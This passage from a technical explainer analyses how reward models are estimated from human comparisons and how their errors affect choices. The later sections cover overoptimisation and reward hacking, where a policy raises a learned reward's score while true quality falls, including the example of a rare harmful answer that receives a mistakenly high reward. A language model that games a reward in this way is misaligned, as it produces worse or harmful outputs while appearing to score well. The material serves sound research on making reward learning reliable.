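The calculations so far mostly assume numerical ratings. When a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, each label records only which response won, not by how much. For a linear reward, the squared error still scales as d/n, but the noise variance σ² is replaced by a quantity that depends on how evenly matched the responses are.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

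Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers the first response equal the difference between the two rewards. If that difference is Δ, the probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. When the reward is a linear score ⟨β*, φ(x, y)⟩, the difference between responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x is

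Δ = ⟨β*, z⟩, where z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂).

Liu and colleagues point out that estimating β* is then a logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no labels, with z as the input. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is the set of coefficients that makes the observed choices most probable.

Anything that adds the same amount to both rewards cancels out of z, including a constant feature and any feature that depends only on the prompt. You therefore can't tell from comparisons whether the answers to a prompt are all good or all bad. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) deals with this by requiring the coefficients to add up to zero. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applies the same constraint to the scores of separate items.

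If each response has a separate reward, the comparisons must also connect all the responses. Suppose raters compare A only with B and C only with D. The data then can't determine whether A is better than C, no matter how many labels the raters give. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) credits Pukdee and colleagues with showing that the number of comparisons needed to order responses correctly depends on this connectivity and the size of the reward gaps.

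### The counterpart of σ²d/n

Let Y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. Its first derivative with respect to the coefficients is −(Y − p)z, and its second derivative is p(1 − p)zzᵀ. The MLE makes the first derivatives add up to zero. Expanding this condition around β* gives, for large n,

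β̂ − β* ≈ H⁻¹ · (1/n)((Y₁ − p₁)z₁ + … + (Yₙ − pₙ)zₙ), where H = E[p(1 − p)zzᵀ].

This has the same form as the OLS error, with Y − p as the noise. Since Y − p has variance p(1 − p), the average of the terms (Y − p)z has covariance matrix H/n, and the coefficient error has covariance matrix H⁻¹HH⁻¹/n = H⁻¹/n. H is the Fisher information in one comparison, and it weights each pair by p(1 − p).

This weight is largest, at 1/4, when the responses are equally good. If all pairs are near-ties, H is Σ/4, where Σ = E[zzᵀ]. The expected squared error of the reward difference on a new pair is then

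Tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n = 4d/n.

The 4 replaces σ². The label has variance 1/4, and its mean changes by 1/4 for each unit of reward, so the noise variance on the reward scale is (1/4)/(1/4)² = 4.

Yes-or-no labels lose little information about near-ties. Raters would make Bradley-Terry choices if they perceived the reward difference plus logistic noise, which has variance π²/3 ≈ 3.29, and reported only the sign of the sum. OLS on these noisy differences would have an error of 3.29d/n, so recording only the sign raises the number of comparisons needed by about 22%.

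The excess log-loss is approximately half of (β̂ − β*)ᵀH(β̂ − β*). Its average is half the trace of H⁻¹H/n, or d/(2n), however lopsided the pairs are. *Optimal Excess Risk Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization on p-Norm Linear Regression* (El Hanchi and Erdogdu, 2023) gives a formula from classical theory that covers both logistic and linear regression. The expected excess loss is 1/(2n) times the trace of the inverse second-derivative matrix multiplied by the covariance of the first derivative. For a correct logistic model, the second-derivative matrix equals the covariance, so the trace is d and the excess loss is d/(2n). For squared error, the formula gives σ²d/n.

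Suppose a linear reward model has 4,096 features and we collect 100,000 comparisons of near-ties:

- The squared error of a reward difference is 4 × 4,096/100,000 ≈ 0.16.
- The typical error is therefore 0.40 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a true 50% into a predicted 60%.
- The excess log-loss is 4,096/200,000 ≈ 0.02.

Guessing 50% for every pair gives a log-loss of 0.69, so an increase of 0.02 is easy to overlook in a test. Reducing the typical error from 0.4 to 0.1 would take about 1.6 million comparisons.

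### Lopsided comparisons

Raters almost always agree about a pair in which one response is much better, so the label adds little to what we could have predicted. The last column of the table shows how many of these comparisons provide as much information as one near-tie with the same feature difference.

| Reward difference | Probability that the better response wins | Information, p(1 − p) | Comparisons equal to one near-tie |
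|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |

Suppose a dataset pairs every good answer with an obviously bad one, so all reward differences are close to 5. Learning how raters weigh tone or length, which vary from pair to pair, would then take about 38 times as many comparisons as with pairs of nearly equal reward.

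### A finite-sample guarantee and its constant

The approximations above hold for large samples. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for any sample size. They assume that every feature vector φ has length at most L and that β* has length at most B, and they restrict the MLE to vectors of that length. Their Lemma 3.1 is that, for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖β̂ − β*‖_(Σ̂ + λI) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

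where γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)).

The matrix Σ̂ is the average of zzᵀ over the training pairs, I is the identity matrix, and ‖v‖_M stands for √(vᵀMv). C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. If the training pairs cover every direction, we can set λ to zero, and the left side becomes the root mean square error of the reward differences on those pairs. Otherwise, a positive λ makes the left side include error in the uncovered directions, but it also adds a λB² term to the bound.

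The bound has the right dependence on d and n, but its constant grows exponentially with LB. The bound on squared error contains 1/γ², which is about 26 when LB = 1 and about 23,000 when LB = 5. These values are too low because each reward can lie anywhere between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. The proof in the appendix has 2LB in the exponents, which raises 1/γ² to about 91 when LB = 1 and about 490 million when LB = 5.

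Even with the smaller constant, the bound is useless in our example. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and LB = 5, the first term under the square root is at least 927, but the limits on L and B already guarantee a squared error of at most 400.

Two steps in the proof produce the factor 1/γ²:

- Zhu and colleagues replace p(1 − p) with its smallest possible value, γ, for every pair, even though most pairs may be much closer to a tie.
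- They bound the noise Y − p only by the fact that it is never larger than 1. But the noise in a lopsided comparison has a variance of just p(1 − p), because the label is nearly certain.

If we keep the true noise variance, the squared error in a large sample is at most d/(γn). When every pair has a reward difference of 5, the error equals this bound, and the factor multiplying d/n is 150 rather than 23,000. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar improvement for adaptively chosen comparisons. An earlier bound on the loss from acting on the fitted reward grew with κ, which plays the role of 1/γ, and the paper's bound grows with √κ.

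### What strong preferences really cost

In real data, reward differences vary from pair to pair. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) analyses a correct logistic model with normally distributed inputs. Let s be the standard deviation of the true reward differences, and suppose it is at least e ≈ 2.7. A sample of order s(d + log(1/δ)) is then necessary and sufficient for the maximum likelihood estimator to exist with probability 1 − δ. In samples of that size, the excess log-loss is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, with no factor of s. The paper also reviews earlier bounds, including one for a wider class of inputs that grows exponentially with s and one for normal inputs that grows as s³.

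The exponential factor disappears because normally distributed reward differences always include some near-ties. The share of near-ties falls only as 1/s, and so does the information about any direction unrelated to the reward. Information about the reward's overall scale, which is only one of the d directions, falls faster, as 1/s³, because the reward differences in near-ties are small.

We can get a realistic constant from a simulation in Sur and Candès (2018), *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, where the log-odds have variance 5, so about 95% of the probabilities lie between 1% and 99%. The classical standard error reported there implies an average p(1 − p) of 0.141. The large-sample squared error is therefore about 7.1d/n, not quite twice the value for near-ties. In our example, the squared error is 0.29, so the typical error is 0.54. Even if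 we ignore the most extreme 5% of pairs, the largest reward difference is about 4.5, which makes 1/γ² about 8,000.

For other inputs, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially. Chardon and colleagues show that this can happen even when the inputs have thin tails. Preventing it also requires, roughly, enough near-ties that differ along every direction other than the reward direction. A dataset that only pairs good answers with obviously bad ones fails this condition.

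If we only want to rank responses, the scale of the reward doesn't matter and strong preferences help. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, study how many examples it takes to learn the direction of β* to within a distance ε, where both the true and the estimated direction have length 1. For normal inputs, and up to logarithmic factors, the answer is of order

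- d/(s²ε²) if s is below about 1,
- d/(sε²) if s is between about 1 and 1/ε,
- d/ε if s is larger still.

At ε = 0.1, the fitted and true rewards order about 3% of pairs differently. With the constants set to 1, a model with 4,096 features would need 1.6 million comparisons at s = 0.5, about 82,000 at s = 5, and 41,000 at s = 10 or more. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but they show that weak or inconsistent preferences require more data. The absolute coefficient error grows with s, but more slowly than the coefficients do.

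### When the estimate does not exist

OLS has a unique solution once the examples cover all d directions, but logistic regression needs more. If some coefficient vector orders every training pair correctly, doubling it always makes the observed choices more probable, so no finite vector is best. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) states that the MLE exists exactly when every nonzero coefficient vector gets at least one example right and at least one wrong. A linear program can check whether a dataset meets this condition.

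Perfect separation can happen even if the labels are random. For d features with a continuous distribution, the probability that n random labels are separable equals the probability of fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is one half at n = 2d. With 4,096 features, it is about 98% for 8,000 comparisons and about 1% for 8,400. A linear reward model with that many features can therefore fit 8,000 comparisons perfectly without learning anything about preferences.

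When the labels depend on the features, separation is easier and the threshold rises. For log-odds with variance 5, Candès and Sur's formula gives a threshold of about 3.1d, or 12,600 comparisons in our example. Their simulations with 4,000 examples agreed closely with the formula. Their proof assumes normal inputs, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical distributions, which include some with heavy tails.

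A ridge penalty guarantees a finite estimate, and so does limiting the length of the coefficient vector, as Zhu and colleagues do. Another option is the penalty studied in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023). When the data are separable, the penalty or limit determines the scale of the fitted reward, so the model's predicted probabilities need a separate check.

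### Exaggerated rewards

The MLE can be unreliable even well above the separation threshold. In a nearly separable sample, large coefficients fit the choices almost perfectly, so the MLE tends to overestimate their size. Sur and Candès calculated this effect for normal inputs, in the limit where d and n grow in a fixed ratio. The table applies their results for log-odds with variance 5 to a model with 4,096 features. The last two columns compare the squared error that follows from their results with the large-sample value of 7.1d/n.

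| Comparisons | d/n | Average inflation of coefficients | Squared error | Large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 1.17 times | 1.26 | 0.71 |
| 20,480 | 0.2 | 1.50 times | 5.7 | 1.4 |

With five comparisons per feature, the true error is four times what the formula gives. For OLS with normal features at the same ratio, it is only about 25% higher than the formula. Most of the extra error is random variation. In simulations with 4,000 examples and 800 features, the standard deviation of an estimated coefficient was 4.75, compared with 2.66 under classical theory.

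Inflation makes the model overconfident. A response that truly wins 88% of the time has a reward advantage of 2. Inflating this by half, to 3, raises the predicted probability to 95%. Inflating every reward by the same factor doesn't change which response ranks higher, but it matters if a later training step balances the reward against another quantity. Sur and Candès found the same inflation with features that take only the values 0, 1 and 2 before rescaling, so it isn't specific to normally distributed features.

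The bias disappears as d/n goes to zero. With 100,000 comparisons, d/n is 0.04 and the correction is smaller than in either row of the table, but the 0.29 for this sample size is still somewhat optimistic.

The least-squares reasoning remains useful despite these corrections. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2009) showed that a local quadratic approximation of the log-loss is accurate enough to extend many least-squares results to logistic regression with finite samples.

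### Rankings of several responses

Raters can also rank K responses to the same prompt. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of K responses, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to e raised to its reward.

We can fit a preference model to rankings of K items by maximising the likelihood of each whole ranking, or by splitting each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treating them as separate comparisons. OpenAI used the second method for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the right coefficients, and that the first has lower error in large samples. Their finite-sample bound for the first method has an extra factor of K⁴, but they think this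 is because their proof is loose.

The pairs from one ranking aren't independent. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. If the responses are about equally good and their features are independent draws, a choice among m responses contains information equal to (m − 1)/m times the covariance matrix of the features. A ranking of K responses is a series of such choices, from m = K down to m = 2, so it contains K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) times that matrix, compared with 1/2 for a single pair. A similar calculation for the split rankings accounts for the dependence between pairs.

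| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Equivalent independent comparisons, full likelihood | Equivalent independent comparisons, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting rankings into pairs therefore loses only 6% of the information for four responses and 12% for nine. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues with three features, the full likelihood also had lower error for both four and nine responses, with a larger gap for nine. Counting the pairs as independent is a bigger mistake. With 10,000 rankings of nine responses, n is about 108,000 rather than 360,000, so the squared error is more than three times what it would be if all the pairs were independent.

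Long rankings are also hard for people. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Shenfeld and colleagues ask each user about the most uncertain pairs. For a reward shared by all users, Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest labelling the pair with the largest zᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹z, which plays the same role as leverage in OLS.

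Das and colleagues choose the prompt as well as the two responses. After each label, they refit the coefficients and replace Σ̂ with a sum that weights each earlier pair by p(1 − p), so pairs with a predictable winner count for less. They then select the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worst-case loss over prompts from choosing responses with the fitted reward falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

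They also construct a case in which random sampling fails. The feature difference between the better and worse responses is (1, 0) on all but one of N prompts, and (−1/2, √3/2) on the last. The better response has the same reward advantage on every prompt. A random sample much smaller than N probably misses the unusual prompt, and the MLE then puts all its weight on the first feature. That feature has the opposite sign on the unusual prompt, so the fitted model scores the worse response higher there. With 10,000 prompts and 100 comparisons, the probability of this error is at least 98%.

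The example is extreme because it measures failure at the single worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss from one wrong choice would be tiny. Das and colleagues also tested a batch version of their method, which beat random sampling both on film reviews with GPT-2 and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with Gemma 2B.

However, their selection rule applies the weight p(1 − p) only to pairs that already have labels, so it can choose a new pair whose winner is obvious. If the current fit correctly gives one response a 99% chance of winning, the label provides only 4% as much information as the label of a near-tie with the same feature difference. Multiplying the uncertainty score by the predicted p(1 − p) would correct for this, although early predictions may be too inaccurate to rely on.

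## How errors in a reward model affect the choices made with it

The error rates in the earlier sections are averages over many responses. A developer who uses a reward model to choose responses depends on its accuracy on the few responses it scores highest, and some of these score highly only because the model overestimates them.

### Rare types of response

Suppose every response belongs to one type and the reward model has one indicator feature per type. The estimated reward of a type is then the mean of its ratings. A type that makes up 0.01% of n = 100,000 rated responses has ten ratings, so its estimated reward has variance σ²/10 and a typical error of about 0.32σ. But this type adds only σ²/n to the average squared error, the same as every other type.

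Suppose there are 90 common types with 1,000 ratings each and 1,000 rare types with ten ratings each. With d = 1,090, the average excess error is 0.011σ², and its square root is about 0.10σ. One common type has a true reward of 0.5σ, and every other type has a true reward of zero. The estimate for the good type is off by about 0.03σ, but about 57 of the rare types get estimates above 0.5σ by chance, and the highest is usually around 1.0σ. If we choose the type with the highest estimate, we almost always get a rare type with a true reward of zero and lose 0.5σ, nearly five times the typical error.

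### Why the loss falls as 1/√n

Let a* be the best response, â the response with the highest estimated reward, r the true reward and r̂ the estimate. Since r̂(â) is at least r̂(a*), the loss from choosing â satisfies

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)].

The errors on the right-hand side are unsquared. The squared error of a linear reward scales as d/n, so this bound on the loss scales as √(d/n), and halving the bound takes four times as much data.

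The errors at a* and â may be much larger than the average error. Let v be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The error in their estimated reward difference is at most

√(excess error) × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The second factor measures coverage, which is how well the training data represent the direction v. For a feature that is 1 in 0.01% of the data and 0 elsewhere, the factor is 100.

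The square-root rate describes the worst case. Suppose we choose between two responses and the estimated difference between their rewards has a normal error with standard deviation s. If the true difference is Δ, we choose wrongly with probability Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function, so the expected loss is Δ·Φ(−Δ/s). This is largest at Δ ≈ 0.75s, where it is 0.17s. The expected loss is lower when Δ is much smaller, because a mistake then loses little reward, or much larger, because a mistake is then unlikely.

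The average loss over many prompts can fall faster. If the true differences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is about s²/4, which scales as 1/n. With s = 0.1, that is 0.0025, compared with 0.017 if every prompt has the least favourable difference.

### Four responses and one unlucky label

More data doesn't help if it leaves out the comparison that matters. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four responses to a single prompt. Leaving out a feature that is always zero, the responses are:

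| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The true coefficients are −1 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, provides all the information about the first coefficient.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a₂ wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the MLE gives the first feature a positive coefficient, so a₁ or a₂ gets the highest estimated reward. Choosing either instead of a₄ loses at least 1. The average loss therefore stays near 0.27 even in very large samples, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

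The number of informative comparisons in this example stays at one as n grows. If 1% of the comparisons were between a₂ and a₃, a dataset of 100,000 would contain 1,000 of them, and the MLE would almost certainly get the sign right. So the example shows only that the MLE fails when coverage is poor.

### Pessimistic estimates

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to reduce the estimated reward of responses that the data cover badly. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The method chooses a policy as follows:

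1. Fit the MLE, β̂.
2. Collect every coefficient vector whose distance from β̂ is at most f, where f is the error bound from Lemma 3.1 in the previous section. With high probability, this set contains the true coefficients.
3. For each policy, compute the lowest average reward that any vector in the set gives it.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

If m is the policy's average feature vector, step 3 gives

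⟨β̂, m − v⟩ − f·√((m − v)ᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹(m − v)).

Here v is a reference vector, the same for all policies. It is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. Suppose the data compare only responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). These data contain no information about the first coefficient, so without a reference vector the penalty grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Subtracting (1, 0) from both feature vectors removes the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

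In the four-response example, the bound f shrinks as 1/√n, but the coverage factor for a₁ and a₂ grows as √n. Their penalty therefore stays large enough to rule them out, while the penalty for a₄ shrinks to zero. The method may choose a₃ until it has enough data to favour a₄, but choosing a₃ instead of a₄ lowers the reward by only 0.1.

Subtracting four standard errors from each estimate is a simpler version that works for the rare types. The good common type then scores about 0.37σ, while even the most overestimated rare type usually scores below zero. But a rare type with a true reward of 1σ would usually also score below the common type.

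With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most

C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · √((m* − v)ᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹(m* − v)),

where m* is the average feature vector of the best policy. The other symbols have the same meaning as in Lemma 3.1. The proof uses the fact that the pessimistic value of a policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The chosen policy also has at least as high a pessimistic value as the best policy. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy, and errors at bad responses drop out. The data need to cover only the best policy well.

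No method can improve on this rate in general. Let Λ be an upper limit on the coverage factor of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, every method has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). Their construction has d/3 prompts. For each prompt, one of the two candidates for best response appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons. When the candidates' rewards differ by about Λ√(d/n), there are too few comparisons to tell which is better. Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the data needed, as does halving the tolerated loss.

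### When greedy choices are enough

Developers who use a reward model to train a language model usually penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, the model they started from. They usually measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of the ratio of new to reference probability. The training objective is the average reward minus KL/η, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(ηr), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

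*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can make pessimism unnecessary. "Greedy" here means inserting the estimated reward r̂ into the formula without correction. The resulting policy still chooses at random, so it doesn't always pick the response with the highest estimate.

Two properties of the formula explain the result. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of e^η. With η = 1, a response with a reference probability of 0.0001 can reach at most 0.00027, however much its reward is overestimated. The loss in the penalised objective is also at most η times the average squared error of the estimated rewards, because small errors change the probabilities only slightly. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and η = 1. If r̂ rates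 one of them 0.1 higher than the other, the policy picks it 52.5% of the time, which lowers the objective by 0.00125. Halving the error reduces this loss to a quarter.

The loss is therefore proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of comparisons is at least

6η·e^(2η + 1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε.

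N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must be finite in number and include the true one. C is the largest ratio of a response pair's probability under the reference policy to its frequency in the data. Earlier work had reached the same 1/ε dependence with pessimistic estimates.

This doesn't contradict the four-response example. The data there never include a₄, so C is infinite for any reference policy that might produce it, and the theorem doesn't apply.

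The two results also measure loss against different policies. Zhu and colleagues compare with the best response, while Wu and colleagues compare with the best policy under the KL penalty. If the reference policy picks the four responses with equal probability and η = 1, the best policy under the penalty has an average reward of −0.22, even when it uses the true rewards. This is 0.32 below the best response's reward of 0.1.

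Raising η reduces this shortfall but makes the guarantee much weaker. The factor 6η·e^(2η + 1) is about 120 for η = 1 and 1.8 million for η = 5. Even with exact estimates, we need η ≈ 6 to keep the average reward within 0.1 of the best of four equally likely responses, whatever their true rewards. The factor is then about 16 million. Wu and colleagues note that the exponential factor may not be necessary. Their simulations used six responses and η = 1, and collected new comparisons during training. Greedy choices had only slightly higher total losses than methods that deliberately favour uncertain responses to learn about them.

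### Low test error and high regret

The guarantees above depend on the method used to fit the rewards. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) instead ask what we can conclude from a reward model's test error alone. They measure the average absolute error as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They scale regret so that it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

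If the data distribution gives every possible input a positive probability, a low enough test error guarantees low regret. But "low enough" depends on the rarest input. For repeated choices on a single prompt, the condition in Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper becomes

test error < (share of the rarest response) × (tolerated regret)/√2.

For a share of 0.0001 and a tolerated regret of 0.1, the test error must be below 0.000007. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is an average error of less than 0.00003 points. With 4,096 features and σ² = 1, reaching it by least squares would take roughly three trillion ratings. The condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

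For any fixed limit on test error, some data distributions allow high regret. Suppose a bad policy uses only responses whose total share of the data is below that limit. A reward model can rate these responses above all others and still stay within the limit if it is right about everything else. The summary's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space is so rare in the training data that a mistaken high reward for it barely changes the test error.

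If there are enough bad policies with no responses in common, no data distribution is safe. For example, if the permitted error is 0.01 and there are 100 such policies, the responses of at least one must make up 0.01 or less of the data.

In these results, a distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model with the permitted error leads to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce that model. The worst case puts all the error on one response, but least squares spreads it more evenly. In the example with 1,090 types, each rare type accounts for only 1/1,090 of the expected squared error. A guarantee based on test error alone would therefore require the three trillion ratings, but that figure is not a forecast of what a project needs.

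Fluri and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem if every prompt has a bad response that is rare enough under the reference policy. Wu and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1. With η = 5, a response with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of about 2.8 before the policy chooses it half the time. Unbounded rewards can differ by that much, but rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1.

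### Choosing the best of k responses

A simple way to use a reward model is best-of-k selection, which means sampling k responses and keeping the one with the highest estimated reward. For the 1,090 types, with responses drawn in the same proportions as in the training data, the average rewards of the selected response are approximately:

| Responses sampled (k) | Estimated reward | True reward |
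|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005σ | 0.005σ |
| 10 | 0.17σ | 0.045σ |
| 100 | 0.53σ | 0.18σ |
| 1,000 | 0.79σ | 0.002σ |

At first, a larger k makes the sample more likely to contain the good type. Beyond about 100 responses, the sample nearly always contains an overestimated rare type as well. The true reward then falls while the estimated reward keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. Here the overoptimisation comes entirely from noise in the ratings, because the reward model is well-specified and its estimates are unbiased.

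*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) studies selection by a judge with a systematic error. In its model, a Bayesian linear regression draws k numerical answers to a question from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The judge has its own linear prediction and prefers the answer closest to it.

If the judge's prediction is exactly right, the expected squared error for large k is

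(πs²/k²)·e^(Δ²/s²),

where Δ is the distance between the mean of the sampled answers and the truth. The distance from the truth to the nearest of k samples shrinks as 1/k, so its square shrinks as 1/k². With Δ = 0, 100 samples reduce the squared error from s² to about 0.0003s².

If the judge is wrong, the selected answer approaches the judge's prediction rather than the truth as the number of sampled answers, k, grows. Suppose the sampled answers are centred on the truth with standard deviation s, and the judge is off by 2s. The expected squared error is s² for a single answer but approaches 4s² as k grows. Halder and Pehlevan show that, with a sufficiently wrong judge, the error can fall and then rise as k increases, so an intermediate k is best. Choosing at random with a preference for higher scores can then work better than always taking the top answer.

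The same pattern appeared when Llama 3 8B answered school mathematics problems and Mistral 7B judged the answers. There was again a best number of samples and a best amount of randomness. Giving the judge more detailed instructions reduced the best amount of randomness but hardly changed the best number of samples.

### The 2022 overoptimisation experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

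Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score was approximately

- D(α − βD) for best-of-k selection,
- D(α − β log D) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-k, the gold score peaks at D = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to k = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to k = 60,000. Because the KL divergence of best-of-k is log k − (k − 1)/k, this sixtyfold increase in k raised it only from 5.9 to 10.

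More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the policy's training early, and it didn't raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

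Gao and colleagues also worked out what random error alone would do. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, the share of any apparent gain that is real is

Var(true reward)/(Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy. This kind of noise therefore can't explain the observed decline in true reward. The noise in the table of 1,090 types is different because its variance is 100 times as large for rare types as for common ones.

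We can correct for unequal noise by shrinking each type's estimate by its own factor. If the true rewards had mean zero and variance 0.01σ² across types, we would multiply the estimates by 0.91 for common types and 0.09 for rare ones. The good type would then score about 0.45σ and the luckiest rare type about 0.09σ.

### Later measurements

Overoptimisation also occurs with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with a reward based on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), response quality also declines under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

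A decline isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model scores every response too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so best-of-k selection can't make the results worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question of data size that the 2022 experiments had left open. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation τ, and a prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. With n comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the reference policy is at most

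τ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The limit on data arises because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to a given prompt. The best of that many normal draws is only about τ√(2 log(2pn)) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pn), which means that doubling K requires squaring pn.

They also prove that if the proxy equals the expected true reward given the data, every policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward. Optimising such a proxy can't lower the true reward on average, but computing it requires the correct prior distribution of rewards.

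Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on these labels and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-k reached for any k up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log n explained 99.0%, √n explained 80.3%, and n explained 57.1%. The experiment therefore barely distinguishes √(log n) from log n.

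This slow growth is consistent with the √(d/n) rate, which describes how far a policy falls short of the best one when d is fixed. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, each response has its own independent reward, so the number of rewards to learn grows with the number of responses, and there is always a better response to find.

Accuracy on a fixed test set can also be a poor guide to choosing a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of AI judge for creative writing. One wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two stories, and the other gave only its choice. On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, language models trained with the answer-only judges reached higher peak ratings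 from the gold judge.

When the judges and language models each had 4 billion parameters, the language model trained with the answer-only judge reached a peak rating of 961, and the one trained with the reasoning judge reached 803. The second model's rating then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached with a reasoning judge that was not trained for the task. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A smaller follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

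## What changes when the true relation is not linear

Most of the calculations so far assume that the true mean of the label is a linear function of the features. If the relation is curved, a linear fit has an additional error that more data can't remove. The rest of the error still shrinks as 1/n, but it may be several times larger than σ²d/n.

### Three parts of the prediction error

Let m(X) be the gap between the true mean of the label at X and the best linear predictor. Hsu and colleagues split each label into three terms:

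Y = ⟨β*, X⟩ + m(X) + noise.

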